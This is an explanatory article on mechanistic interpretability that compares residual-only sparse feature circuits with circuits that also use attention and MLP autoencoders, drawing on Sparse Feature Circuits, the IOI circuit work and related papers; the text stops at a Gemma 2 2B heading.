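# Sparse feature circuits: are residual-stream autoencoders enough, or are attention and MLP autoencoders needed?

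## The residual stream, attention, MLPs and sparse autoencoders

A sparse feature circuit is a graph that explains one behaviour of a neural network, usually a language model. Its nodes are features, which are directions in the network's internal activations that respond to something a person can name, such as plural nouns or the end of a relative clause. Its edges show which features influence which others on the way to the output. Researchers find the features with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks trained on the larger network's activations. In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, SAEs can be trained on activations from several places.

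In the LessWrong thread *sae sparse feature graph using only residual layers*, a user asked whether it makes sense to extract such a graph for a behaviour of GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer OpenAI model, from the residual layers only, or whether "we need all mlp and attention as well". The person who replied thought residual layers would be enough, but expected others to object. They said that many people who work on circuits also use autoencoders on attention and MLP outputs, or experiment with transcoders, which are sparse networks that imitate what an MLP computes. They added that the choice depends on how much one cares about being able to state what an attention head or an MLP is doing, or whether one is "happy to just talk about features".

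The reply named Sam Marks as the person to ask. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method the thread discusses, which uses autoencoders on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream. The asker had already found that the code failed on GPT-2, whose activation vectors differ in size from those of Pythia, the model family for which Marks and colleagues had trained autoencoders. The answer was that autoencoders are specific to a model. Applying the method to a new model therefore requires finding or training a dictionary of features for every site in the graph. GPT-2 Small needs 12 dictionaries with one residual site per layer, or 36 if attention and MLP outputs get their own.

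### One layer of a transformer

A transformer keeps one vector for each token position, called the residual stream, and adds to it layer by layer. The vector begins as an embedding of the token, and after the last layer a final matrix turns it into logits, one score for each possible next token. Each layer has two sublayers, attention and a feed-forward network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which read from the stream and add their output back to it. Attention moves information from one token position to another, while the MLP works on each position separately.

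In GPT-2 and in Google's Gemma models the sublayers run in sequence. If x is the stream on entering a layer, then, leaving out the normalisation steps,

x′ = x + Attn(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

and x″ goes on to the next layer. The MLP reads x′, the stream after attention has written to it. Pythia has a parallel design, in which both sublayers read the same input:

x″ = x + Attn(x) + MLP(x)

The post *finding sparse linear connections between features in llms* notes this departure from the usual architecture and gives better use of GPU hardware as the likely reason. In GPT-2 or Gemma, an attention feature can act on an MLP feature in the same layer, so a circuit graph may need an edge between them, but Pythia's architecture rules out such edges.

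Each attention or MLP sublayer only adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream after eight layers of GPT-2 Small equals the embedding plus sixteen sublayer outputs. An autoencoder on the stream describes that sum, while one on a sublayer's output describes a single term in it.

An attention layer in turn consists of heads, twelve per layer in GPT-2 Small, whose outputs add up. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, describe each head by two matrices. The QK matrix determines the attention pattern, that is, how much weight A(t,s) position t gives to each earlier position s. The OV matrix determines what the head copies from there. Again without normalisation, the output of a head at position t is

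h(t) = Σₛ A(t,s) · W_OV · x(s)

The question of what an attention head does can mean why it attended to certain positions or what information it moved from them.

In this literature, "attention output" can mean the vector before or after the attention layer's output projection, and the choice affects what we can learn from a feature. The layer concatenates the results of its heads, which in GPT-2 Small makes twelve blocks of 64 numbers, then multiplies them by the output projection and adds the result to the residual stream. Researchers can train an autoencoder on either vector. Before the projection, each block of coordinates belongs to one head, so a feature's direction shows how much each head contributes to it. After the projection, the heads' contributions are combined, but the vector lies in the same space as the residual stream, so we can compare its features directly with residual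 ones. Marks and colleagues use the phrase for the vector after the projection.

### From activations to features

Single neurons make poor nodes, since most of them respond to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder replaces them with a larger set of directions, few of which are active at once. In the simplest version, which Marks and colleagues use for Pythia, an encoder matrix E turns the activation vector x into a list f of feature activations, and a decoder matrix D turns the list back into a vector:

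f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = D f + b

Here b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises the squared distance between x and its reconstruction x̂, plus a penalty λ Σᵢ fᵢ on the feature activations. The penalty makes the code sparse. A larger λ leaves fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

The reconstruction is never perfect, and circuit work has to put the remainder somewhere. Writing vᵢ for the columns of D, each a vector of length one, and ε(x) for the remainder, one gets

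x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

This holds exactly, since ε(x) is by definition whatever the dictionary misses. Replacing x with the right-hand side therefore splits it into separate terms without changing the model's output. Marks and colleagues keep ε(x) in the graph as an error node, a single vector without an interpretation. In their preprint, they report that the errors of their Pythia autoencoders account for 1 to 15% of the variance in x. Variance is a poor guide to causal importance, however, because a behaviour can depend on just the part that the dictionary misses. An error node with a large effect shows where something influences the behaviour, but not what it is.

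### Measuring what a feature does

Any given graph has thousands of candidate features, most of them irrelevant to the behaviour being studied. To find the relevant ones, Marks and colleagues use pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. One of their tasks, which recurs in later work, is subject-verb agreement across a relative clause. After "The girls that the teacher sees", the model should assign a higher probability to "have" than to "has". The nearest noun, "teacher", is singular, so the model has to retain the number of "girls" across the clause. The other input in the pair replaces "girls" with "girl". The behaviour is measured by a metric m, which here is the log probability of "have" minus that of "has".

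A node a in the graph is the activation of a feature, or an error vector, at a particular token position. Take the singular sentence as the clean input and the plural one as the patch. The indirect effect of the node is the change in m when one runs the model on the clean input but overwrites this node with its value from the patch input:

IE(a) = m(x_clean | do(a = a_patch)) − m(x_clean)

It measures how much of the behaviour passes through this node. When there is only one input, Marks and colleagues set the node to zero instead. Both methods require actually intervening on the model, with a separate run for each node, which is too many runs when the nodes are autoencoder features.

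Attribution patching replaces the intervention by a gradient:

IE(a) ≈ ∂m/∂a (at a_clean) · (a_patch − a_clean)

This is a first-order Taylor approximation, which treats m as linear in a. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for all nodes. For a feature, the gradient is the dot product of vᵢ with the gradient of m at x. If that product is 0.5 and a plural-noun feature goes from 0 on the clean input to 3 on the patch, the feature's estimated effect is to move m by 1.5 in favour of "have".

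(There is a trap in the implementation. If one computes the error as x − x̂ in the ordinary way, each change in a feature produces an equal and opposite change in the error, and every feature gets a gradient of zero. Marks and colleagues avoid this by blocking the gradient through the error term.)

A straight line can be badly wrong. Suppose that m = a², with a = 0 on the clean input and a = 2 on the patch. The true effect is 4, but the slope at zero is zero, and attribution patching gives 0. Integrated gradients averages the slope at N points between the two values:

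IE(a) ≈ (1/N) Σ_α ∂m/∂a (at α·a_clean + (1 − α)·a_patch) · (a_patch − a_clean)

where α runs over 0, 1/N, …, (N − 1)/N. This approximates the effect by following the curve of m from one value to the other. With N = 10, the number that Marks and colleagues use, the estimate in the toy case is 4.4. In real models they found attribution patching accurate for most nodes but too low for the first MLP and the early residual layers, and so they chose integrated gradients. The price grows with N and with the number of nodes that lie one behind another, because the method cannot treat a node and its descendant in the same pass. A graph with fewer autoencoder sites in series is therefore cheaper to score as well as cheaper to train for. The technique has remained in use: *SCALAR* (2025), a benchmark for how sparsely the features of different autoencoders interact, ranks the connections between them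 by integrated gradients.

An edge needs a score of its own. For an edge from an upstream node u to a downstream node d it is

IE(u→d) ≈ ∂m/∂d · ∂d/∂u · (u_patch − u_clean)

which approximates the part of u's effect on m that passes through d. The formula serves for edges between the stream and a sublayer. Between two residual nodes in successive layers it would count too much, since u also reaches d by way of the attention and MLP nodes in between, and those paths have edges already. Marks and colleagues therefore subtract them:

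IE(u→d) ≈ ∂m/∂d · (∂d/∂u − Σₖ ∂d/∂k · ∂k/∂u) · (u_patch − u_clean)

with k running over the nodes in between. If the graph has no attention or MLP nodes, there is nothing to subtract, and the residual edge contains everything that the layer did.

The method uses two thresholds to select the circuit. It averages each node's score over many examples and keeps the nodes whose average exceeds the first threshold in absolute value, then does the same for edges with the second. When all examples follow a template, so that the subject is always in the same position, a feature counts as a separate node at each position. For ordinary text, the method sums a feature's effects over positions, so the feature appears as a single node.

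### Faithfulness, completeness and a task about names

Scores for single nodes do not guarantee that the nodes jointly produce the behaviour. To test this, Marks and colleagues run the model with every node outside the circuit C set to its average value over the data, an operation called mean ablation. It removes what varies from one example to the next and keeps what is constant. With M for the full model and ∅ for a circuit without any nodes,

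faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Suppose the correct verb leads by 3.0 on average in the full model, by 0.2 when everything is ablated, and by 2.3 when only the circuit is intact. Faithfulness is then (2.3 − 0.2) / (3.0 − 0.2) = 0.75. The value can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer. A circuit that keeps its error nodes may score well because these uninterpreted vectors account for much of its performance, in which case the circuit doesn't explain that performance.

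Measuring completeness reverses the test: one ablates the circuit, leaves the rest of the model intact, and computes the same ratio. If the correct verb's lead is now 0.48, the ratio is 0.1, and the model has little left to do the task with. A low ratio is better here, because a high one means that the behaviour has another route that the graph does not contain.

Such routes do occur, as the other recurring task shows. Indirect object identification (IOI) asks a model to continue sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that is not the subject of the last clause. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the task, found over 100,000 examples that GPT-2 Small gives the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. (*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a recent study of autoencoder features on the same model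 and task, puts accuracy at about 80%. The two figures may not measure the same thing: a model can rank "Mary" above "John" and still prefer some third word.)

Wang and colleagues explained IOI in terms of attention heads. Some heads detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. "S-inhibition" heads carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers "name-mover" heads away from "John", so that they attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

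This makes IOI a useful standard for feature circuits, because there is something definite to recover. Wang and colleagues separated two signals in what the S-inhibition heads write: the identity of the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence. The position has more than twice the effect on the result. A list of heads does not by itself contain this information, so they had to construct altered sentences to find it. A good enough dictionary of features might show the two signals as separate nodes.

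Their circuit of 26 heads keeps 87% of the model's average lead for the right name. But when they knocked out all the name-mover heads in the full model, the lead fell by only 5%, because "backup" heads took over the copying. Wang and colleagues therefore use a stricter notion of completeness than the one above, which requires the circuit and the model to perform alike when any subset K of the circuit is removed from both. If K is the whole circuit, this compares an empty circuit with the model without C, which is what Marks and colleagues measure. Including the other subsets makes the test much harder. A search for the worst subset found a discrepancy of 3.09, against a lead of 3.56 in the intact model, so even this much-studied circuit is incomplete by Wang and colleagues' own standard.

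The head-level account also doesn't explain what the MLPs do. Wang and colleagues left them intact throughout their analysis of the heads. In a preliminary check, the model still did the task well when they removed any single MLP other than the first, but it failed when they removed every MLP after the first at once.

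## What a graph of residual features contains and leaves out

Wang and colleagues explained IOI by the work of particular attention heads. A residual-only circuit has no heads among its nodes, and no MLPs either. Its nodes are features of the stream between layers, and whatever the sublayers do has to fit into the edges. The case for building circuits this way is short:

1. Whatever a layer receives from earlier layers reaches it through the residual stream.
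2. An autoencoder on the stream after layer L takes all of this as its input.
3. Therefore, a set of features from that autoencoder can be enough to preserve the model's output.

The post *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* relies on this argument to search for circuits in a nine-billion-parameter model with only a few residual autoencoders. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) builds residual-only graphs for image models for a similar reason. It argues that the residual stream preserves the flow of information and that a graph built on it can bypass the complexity of attention.

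### The bottleneck argument

The architecture makes all information that passes between layers go through the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel between layers that does no processing itself. Capturing all the information requires taking the stream at every token position, because attention in the next layer can retrieve information from any earlier position. A sublayer's output is only part of what later layers read, so even a perfect description of what the MLP in layer 5 wrote may omit most of what layer 6 uses.

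The second premise needs more care, because the task may depend on information that the autoencoder receives but fails to reconstruct. Elhage and colleagues expected the residual stream to be unusually hard to interpret because it has to carry so much information. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions 100 to 1.

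Dropping the error of a residual autoencoder also does more harm than dropping the error of a sublayer autoencoder. All later layers lose whatever the residual dictionary missed, whereas dropping an attention autoencoder's error makes only one term of the stream's sum slightly wrong. Marks and colleagues found that removing the residual error nodes from their circuits severely disrupted the model, while removing the attention and MLP error nodes did less damage.

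The conclusion is therefore only that a set of features can be enough. Measuring faithfulness shows whether a given dictionary has such a set, and whether the set is small enough for a person to read. A commenter on the Gemma post called its claim about residual layers "kind of trivial". As a claim about transformers it is trivial, because it holds at any layer of any model, however bad the dictionary. The post's reply was that its autoencoders are interpretable bottlenecks. Because each one needs so few features, one can understand the block of layers between two of them from its inputs and outputs. But the argument doesn't limit the number of features, so it takes an experiment to show that a few are enough.

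### Where the argument stops

The same commenter gave an example of how little the conclusion implies. If we train only one autoencoder, on the stream after the last layer, its features will lie close to the model's output, and one of them might mean "a plural verb comes next". Keeping the relevant features and replacing the rest with their averages preserves the lead of "have" over "has", up to the reconstruction error, so faithfulness is near 1. Ablating the relevant features destroys the lead, so the completeness ratio is near 0. The circuit does very well on both measures, yet it contains nothing about how the model detected that the subject was plural.

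The commenter objected to skipping layers and was "basically on board" with using the residual stream alone. But the point applies more widely, because each additional residual autoencoder adds another snapshot of the same kind. More snapshots do help locate where a feature arises. If a feature is absent after layer 4 and present after layer 5, and the dictionaries are reliable, then layer 5 produced it. With autoencoders ten layers apart, we know only that the feature arose somewhere in those ten layers.

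Token positions can also show that attention was involved, because only attention moves information between tokens. If a plural-noun feature at "girls" influences a feature at "sees", some attention head must have moved information between them, but the graph doesn't show which head or why it attended to "girls". When both features are at the same position, the graph doesn't separate the effect of attention from that of the MLP. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* acknowledges that its circuits, by design, contain what later layers need and leave out how, when and where the model computed it.

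Faithfulness and completeness cannot detect this gap because both depend only on the final output. For that reason, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* adds a test called causality, which ablates the circuit's nodes in one layer and measures how far the activations of its nodes in later layers fall. A single autoencoder on the last layer has no later nodes to measure. A graph that does well on this test has real causal links between its features, but the test measures each link as a whole, so finding out what a link consists of requires breaking it into its components.

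### The three parts of an edge

Take a source feature in the stream that enters a layer, at token position s, and a target feature in the stream that leaves it, at position t. The source has activation a and direction v_s, so it contributes the vector a·v_s to the stream. The target has direction v_t. In a sequential layer such as those of GPT-2 and Gemma, again without normalisation, the stream at t becomes

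x″(t) = x(t) + Σ_h Σᵣ A_h(t,r) · W_OV,h · x(r) + MLP(x′(t))

with h running over the heads and r over the positions they can attend to. The dot product of v_t with each of the three terms measures how much that term adds in the target's direction. Keeping only what comes from the source gives

edge = skip + attention + MLP

skip = a (v_t · v_s) if s = t, otherwise 0

attention = a Σ_h A_h(t,s) (v_t · W_OV,h v_s)

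MLP ≈ v_t · J δ

In the last line, δ is the source's contribution to x′(t), the vector that the MLP reads, and J is the matrix of the MLP's derivatives at that vector. Multiplying the edge by the gradient of the metric m with respect to the target gives its effect on the model's output. In their all-component graphs, Marks and colleagues subtract the paths through attention and MLP nodes from a residual edge, which leaves only the skip part.

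*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) applies this decomposition to residual features in adjacent layers of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its formula for the attention part is also multiplied by the target's activation, and each head's contribution is its term in the sum over h. The paper takes v_t from the decoder and treats the encoder only as a tool for finding activations. If one differentiates through the encoder instead, the target's row of the encoder matrix replaces v_t, and the edge splits in the same way.

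The skip part is linear because the layer passes x(t) on unchanged, so doubling the source's activation doubles its contribution. The attention part is linear only if the attention patterns are held fixed. Elhage and colleagues explain this with a thought experiment in which the model is run twice. The first run records the attention weights A_h(t,s), and the second uses them in place of the ones the model would compute. With these weights fixed, each head multiplies vectors by a constant matrix and adds them up. The number v_t · W_OV,h v_s depends only on the model's parameters and the two directions, so it is the same for every prompt. The source's activation and the attention its position receives vary between prompts.

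A feature can matter because a head copies it or because it affects where the head attends. Fixing the attention patterns leaves out the second effect. In IOI, the S-inhibition signal at the end of the sentence steers the name-mover heads away from "John". Freezing their attention keeps the edge from the "Mary" feature through these heads, since they copy it, but removes the edge for the signal's effect on where they attend. An ordinary gradient would include that effect, but only as a local approximation, and would combine it with the effect of copying in one number.

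Normalisation complicates the attention and MLP parts but not the skip part, because the layer adds x(t) back unchanged. *MoRFI* (2026), a paper on identifying autoencoder features, writes out the layer in full, with one normalisation before attention and another before the MLP. Each rescales the whole vector by an amount that depends on all its contents, so strengthening one feature weakens the effect of the others. Kamath and colleagues replace this step with a linear approximation. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) normalises each feature separately when calculating how features interact, and notes that this is also an approximation, because the model normalises their combination.

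The MLP part of an edge is only a local approximation, even with attention and normalisation fixed. For example, a neuron might output its input when this is positive and zero otherwise, and write its output straight to the target. On one prompt, the source adds 3.0 to the neuron's input and other features subtract 1.0, for a total of 2.0. The slope there is 1, so the linear estimate of the source's effect is 3.0. But removing the source would lower the output by only 2.0, because the output cannot go below zero. On a second prompt, the source again adds 3.0, but other features subtract 4.0. The neuron is off and its slope is zero, so the MLP part of the edge is zero.

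The same two features are thus strongly connected on one prompt and unconnected on the other. MLPs have no constant for the pair equivalent to v_t · W_OV,h v_s for attention. Kamath and colleagues describe this as a drawback of residual autoencoders, since attributions through MLPs may be uninterpretable or may apply only to the prompt at hand. Integrated gradients improves the estimate for a particular pair of inputs, but the quantity it estimates still depends on those inputs.

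In GPT-2 and Gemma, the split between the attention and MLP parts is also partly a convention, because the MLP part includes information that an attention head moved to position t and the MLP then transformed. In Pythia, attention and the MLP run in parallel within each layer, so a source at another position can influence the target only through the attention part.

### Three constructed examples

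The numbers in these examples are invented. In (a) and (b), the source and target are at the same token position so that all three parts can be present. In these two examples, "attention" refers to heads at that position attending to the position itself.

One edge might have a skip part of 0.5, an attention part of 1.2 and an MLP part of −0.2, while another has a skip part of 1.5 and no attention or MLP part. A residual-only graph shows these edges as identical because both sum to 1.5. Yet attention supplied most of the effect in the first case, while in the second the feature passed through the layer unchanged. The edge alone therefore doesn't show whether the layer computed something or only carried the feature forward.

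Calculating the parts separately would distinguish them without further autoencoders, because the formulas use only the residual directions, the model's weights and its activations on the prompt, which are already available. Adding the parts together loses this information, so someone who wants to credit a sublayer can keep them separate. But a figure of 1.2 for attention is only an amount. It doesn't describe what the heads wrote, which a dictionary for attention outputs might express as a named feature.

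(b) In a parallel layer like Pythia's, the source adds 1.0 to the target through attention and subtracts 1.0 through the MLP, and the skip part is zero. The edge is 0, and any threshold removes it. Yet if one blocks the attention part the target falls by 1.0, and if one blocks the MLP part it rises by 1.0. A graph with separate attention and MLP nodes would keep both paths, provided that each exceeds the threshold. (It would miss two heads of one layer that cancel each other, because their outputs have already been added together when the attention autoencoder receives them.)

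Opposing contributions are plausible. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons clear space in the residual stream by reading information and writing its negative. These heads attend mainly to the current token, as in this example. But the hints concern the deletion of what earlier layers wrote, so they don't show how often two sublayers of the same layer cancel.

For example, a task might involve 20 names that layer 2 writes to the residual stream, layer 10 reads, and the layers in between leave unchanged. If each name gets one feature per dictionary, decomposing only what the layers write gives a circuit with 20 features for the names. Decomposing the stream after each of layers 2 to 9 gives 160, because each name needs a feature in all eight dictionaries. The 20 features at layer 2 mark where the names are written. The other 140 are pass-through features, which appear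 at a layer only because the stream carries earlier information through it unchanged.

The count applies to a circuit for the whole task. For a single sentence with two names, the comparison is between 2 features and 16. Using fewer residual autoencoders also reduces the number of copies. With dictionaries only after layers 4 and 8, there are 40 features for the twenty names, but the graph no longer shows that layer 2 wrote them. An all-component circuit also repeats features because it includes residual nodes, so the smaller count comes from leaving those nodes out.

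Pass-through features result from the same property that makes residual features sufficient. Elhage and colleagues note that information persists in the stream until some layer actively deletes it. A residual dictionary therefore has to represent everything still in the stream. If the circuit has no feature for a name at layer 6, the ablation there removes the name for all later layers, so a faithful circuit must include the name at each autoencoder. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* reports this on IOI, where the names needed features at every autoencoder.

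Copied features seem to be common outside name tasks too. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) looks for the origin of each residual feature by comparing its direction with those in the preceding dictionaries. A close match in the previous layer's residual stream, without one in the attention or MLP output, suggests that the model carried the feature over. A close match only in the attention or MLP output suggests that the feature is new. In Gemma 2 2B, the paper found that few new features appear after layer 18 of 26 and that most come from preceding layers. Similar directions are only evidence that a feature was carried over, but the method offers a way to merge a long chain of copies into one node before anyone reads the graph.

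### What "suffice" may mean

Whether residual features are enough depends on what the circuit is for. The bottleneck argument is about preserving the model's output, which faithfulness measures directly. A few features from a single layer may be enough to preserve it, as long as those features, rather than the error nodes, carry the necessary information.

If the aim is instead to name the intermediate representations, the graph needs dictionaries at several depths, features that a person can interpret, and some evidence that earlier features influence later ones. Residual autoencoders suit this aim because at each depth they cover everything that later layers can use. Sublayer autoencoders cover only what each sublayer adds to the stream. This gives a shorter list, but the reader has to work out what is still in the stream from earlier layers.

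A researcher may also want to know which component turned one feature into another, for example whether it was attention or the MLP in layer 8. The total edge isn't enough to determine this, but splitting it into separate parts for attention and the MLP can be, within the limits of the MLP approximation. Features for the sublayers' outputs can also describe what each sublayer wrote to the residual stream.

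A graph built with frozen attention patterns can't explain why a head attended to a particular position, because it takes the pattern as given. A head's score for a position depends on the residual stream at both the attending position and the attended one. Residual features can describe both, so the necessary dictionaries may already exist. But the explanation involves pairs of features, and an ordinary edge from one source to one target can't represent a pair.

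Finally, a circuit can help people edit a model. Marks and colleagues remove features from a text classifier so that it stops relying on a person's gender, and *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* also uses residual features to correct image classifiers that rely on misleading cues. Such edits require knowing what a feature represents and what happens without it, but where it came from may not matter. Deleting a residual feature has the advantage of withholding its information from every later layer at that position, whichever sublayer wrote it, unless the model can recover the information from other features or other tokens. However, the deletion also affects later components that used the information for something harmless.

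## Autoencoders on every component: Pythia-70M and the Gemma models

Marks and colleagues posted their preprint in March 2024 with circuits for only one model, Pythia-70M, which has six layers and 70 million parameters. They named training autoencoders as the main obstacle to studying larger models and left that problem to others. Later that year, Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope, an open collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. The 2025 version of the preprint, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, uses this collection to add circuits for Gemma 2 2B, which has more than two billion parameters.

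"Sparse Feature Circuits" uses 19 dictionaries for Pythia-70M. One is for the token embeddings, and each of the six layers has three, for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at the end of the layer. Each dictionary has 32,768 features, 64 for every dimension of the residual stream, and was trained on about two billion tokens of text. A residual-only circuit would need six of the 19 dictionaries, or seven with the embeddings.

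### From dictionaries to a graph

Marks and colleagues search for a circuit using the procedure already described. They rewrite each activation as features plus an error, score these nodes by integrated gradients and keep the ones above a threshold. Then they score the edges between the remaining nodes and filter them with a second, lower threshold.

Blocking the gradient through the error term keeps the features' own gradients from vanishing, but it also interferes with the gradients that reach earlier layers. Marks and colleagues fix this by copying the gradient from just after each autoencoder to just before it, so that earlier nodes receive exactly the gradient they would have in the unmodified model.

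The other detail concerns edges that end in an error node. Only the error's effect on m matters, so one can compute the gradient of m with respect to the error, hold that gradient constant, take its dot product with the error, and differentiate the resulting number. This takes two backward passes. The obvious calculation would take 512 in Pythia-70M, one for each number in the error vector.

### Counting each path once

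An edge from a residual feature u to a residual feature d one layer later has to leave out whatever runs through the attention and MLP nodes in between, because those paths already have edges of their own. The two versions of the paper ensure this differently. The ICLR version defines the edge by an intervention. One sets u to its value on the patch input, holds every node k between u and d at its value on the clean input, and records what d becomes:

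d(x_clean | do(u = u_patch, k = k_clean for every k in between))

The edge's weight is the effect on m of setting d to this value. In code, this means treating the intermediate nodes as constants when differentiating d with respect to u. The preprint instead takes the full derivative of d and subtracts, for each intermediate node, the product of the derivatives along the path through it.

The two rules agree for Pythia. Suppose that raising u by 1 raises the attention output by 0.4 and the MLP output by 0.5 in the direction of d, and that the skip connection passes on the full 1. The full derivative is then 1.9. Subtracting 0.4 and 0.5 leaves 1, as does holding both sublayers constant.

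In a sequential layer like those of Gemma, subtracting the products and holding both sublayers constant can give different results, because the MLP reads what attention has just written. Suppose the MLP's output rises by 0.5 for each unit of its input. Raising u by 1 raises the attention output by 0.4, so the MLP's input rises by 1.4 and its output by 0.7, and the full derivative is 2.1. Subtracting the products using full derivatives removes 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 for attention and 0.7 for the MLP, which leaves 0.8, although the skip connection contributes 1. The difference arises because the path from u through attention and then the MLP contributes 0.2, which is subtracted twice. Holding both sublayers constant still gives 1. The preprint covered only Pythia, whose parallel layers have no such path, so this double subtraction doesn't affect its results.

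When the attention and MLP sublayers are held constant, only the skip connection remains, and it carries information within a single token position. In a graph that includes every component, any influence of one token on another therefore passes through an attention node.

### How few nodes explain subject-verb agreement

Marks and colleagues tested the method on four forms of subject-verb agreement. In the simple form, the verb directly follows its subject, as in "The parents are". In the second, the subject and verb are both inside a relative clause. In the third, a relative clause separates them, and in the fourth, a prepositional phrase does, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They searched for circuits on one set of sentence pairs and measured faithfulness on another.

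"Sparse Feature Circuits" measured faithfulness only from layer 2 on in Pythia-70M, because the sentences used to find a circuit and those used to test it contain different words. Early features mostly respond to particular tokens, so a feature for "girls" doesn't help on a sentence about secretaries. The choice is reasonable, but it leaves the first third of each circuit untested.

With that restriction, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of Pythia-70M's performance on these tasks in the 2024 work, while a circuit of single neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half. The gap in completeness was similar. Ablating a few nodes from the feature circuit destroyed performance even with all error nodes left in place, whereas the neuron circuit required ablating hundreds. This second finding is more reassuring about the dictionaries, because it shows that the errors alone cannot produce the behaviour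 once the right features are gone.

The node counts make the features look somewhat better than they should. An error node is a whole vector but counts as one node, the same as a neuron, which is a single number. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the two are not fairly comparable. Later work has also challenged the choice of neurons in the baseline.

Human raters also scored how interpretable the nodes were, from 0 to 100. Neurons drawn at random from Pythia-70M averaged 32.6, and random features averaged 52.8. The 30 features with the largest effects on agreement across a relative clause averaged 62.3, while neurons chosen the same way averaged 30.2. The raters came from an online community of machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, and many of them labelled features by topic and overlooked grammar. This is a weakness in a study of agreement, though it would more likely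 lower the scores of grammatical features than raise them.

### What the error-removal test measures

When Marks and colleagues removed the residual-stream error nodes, even large circuits performed poorly. Removing only the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs reduced performance less. This suggests, but does not establish, that the residual-stream dictionaries matter most and that the others could be omitted.

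The test doesn't support this, because it removes a dictionary's errors, the part of the activation the dictionary missed, and leaves the features in place. If removing the errors at the attention outputs does little harm, then the attention dictionaries have captured most of what the task needs from those outputs, which counts in their favour. Testing whether the circuit needs those features would require removing them.

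The sites also differ in how much depends on them. The paper's appendix reports how well each Pythia-70M dictionary performs when it replaces the activation at its own site and nowhere else:

| Site | Variance missed | Features active per token | Rise in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs | 8–17% | 127–215 | 0.01–0.05 |
| MLP outputs | 1–15% | 5–160 | 0.06–0.15 |
| Residual stream | 4–15% | 54–108 | 0.24–0.58 |

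The ranges are over the six layers. The dictionaries miss similar shares of the variance at all three sites, and yet in every layer the loss rises more than ten times as much for the residual stream as for attention. (The 17% belongs to attention in layer 4, slightly outside the 1–15% that the preprint gives in its main text.)

Layer 4 shows why. Its attention and residual dictionaries both recover 95% of the loss, so each adds 5% of the loss that zeroing the whole activation would add. The attention dictionary adds 0.01, so zeroing the layer's attention output would add only about 0.2. The residual dictionary adds 0.48, so zeroing the stream would add almost 10. Two dictionaries of the same relative quality can therefore add very different amounts of loss. The table's figures also come from replacing one activation at a time. A circuit without residual error nodes has six imperfect reconstructions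 in a row, and each later one receives a stream that the earlier ones have already damaged.

There is a more basic reason why the test can't settle the matter. In a residual-only circuit, the attention and MLP sublayers run as usual, without dictionaries, so leaving out their autoencoders cannot lower faithfulness. The circuit lacks a description of what those sublayers did, which no faithfulness score measures. A proper comparison would build residual-only and all-component circuits for the same task in the same model, then ask which questions about the behaviour could be answered with each. Marks and colleagues plot curves for feature circuits with all errors, with residual errors only and with no errors, and for neurons, but not for a residual-only circuit.

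If anything, the result is a reason for caution about residual-only circuits, which need fewer autoencoders but rely entirely on the ones whose errors do the most damage. These circuits can keep the error nodes, but then uninterpreted vectors account for part of the behaviour, and critics have objected that a score that includes them can reward poor autoencoders.

### The relative-clause circuit

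Marks and colleagues closely examined a circuit small enough to label by hand. It has 86 nodes and explains how Pythia-70M predicts "has" or "have" after "The girl that the teacher sees" or "The girls that the teacher sees". Its faithfulness is 0.21.

They describe two pathways. In the first, embedding and MLP features detect the main subject's number and then promote verbs of that number in general. The second starts with the same detectors, but further features mark where a relative clause or prepositional phrase begins and ends. At the last word of the clause, here "sees", attention brings in the subject's number from its earlier position. Features in the last layers then favour one verb form over the other.

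A residual-only circuit would probably recover the outline of this mechanism. It could contain a plural feature at "girls", a clause feature at "that" and a plural-verb feature at "sees". The attention and MLP nodes add some of the steps in between. Some of the features that detect number are in early-layer MLPs, so the model does more than look up the number in the noun's embedding. The features that act last, in layers 4 and 5, are in attention and the residual stream. This suggests that the model transfers the subject's number late, and it gives a reader attention features to inspect.

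The circuit doesn't explain how attention at "sees" selects "girls" rather than the nearer noun "teacher". The clause-boundary features presumably help. But the score of an edge into an attention node is an ordinary gradient, which mixes where the heads attend with what they copy, and an attention dictionary alone does not separate the two.

A faithfulness of 0.21 means that most of the behaviour lies outside the 86 nodes. This seems to conflict with the claim that fewer than 100 nodes explain most of the performance. Some of the gap may arise because that claim is based on an average over four tasks, and agreement across a clause is not the easiest of them. The evaluation also starts at layer 2, whereas the 86 nodes include embeddings and early MLP features. The two-pathway account describes only the strongest nodes, and the rest of the mechanism could look different.

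The pathways seem to extend beyond this sentence type. The circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase shares over 85% of its features with this one, which suggests that the model handles the two constructions in nearly the same way. The circuits for simple agreement and for agreement inside a clause overlap less with this circuit. They look like a shortened version of it, in which number detectors feed directly into features that promote a verb form.

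### Gemma 2 2B

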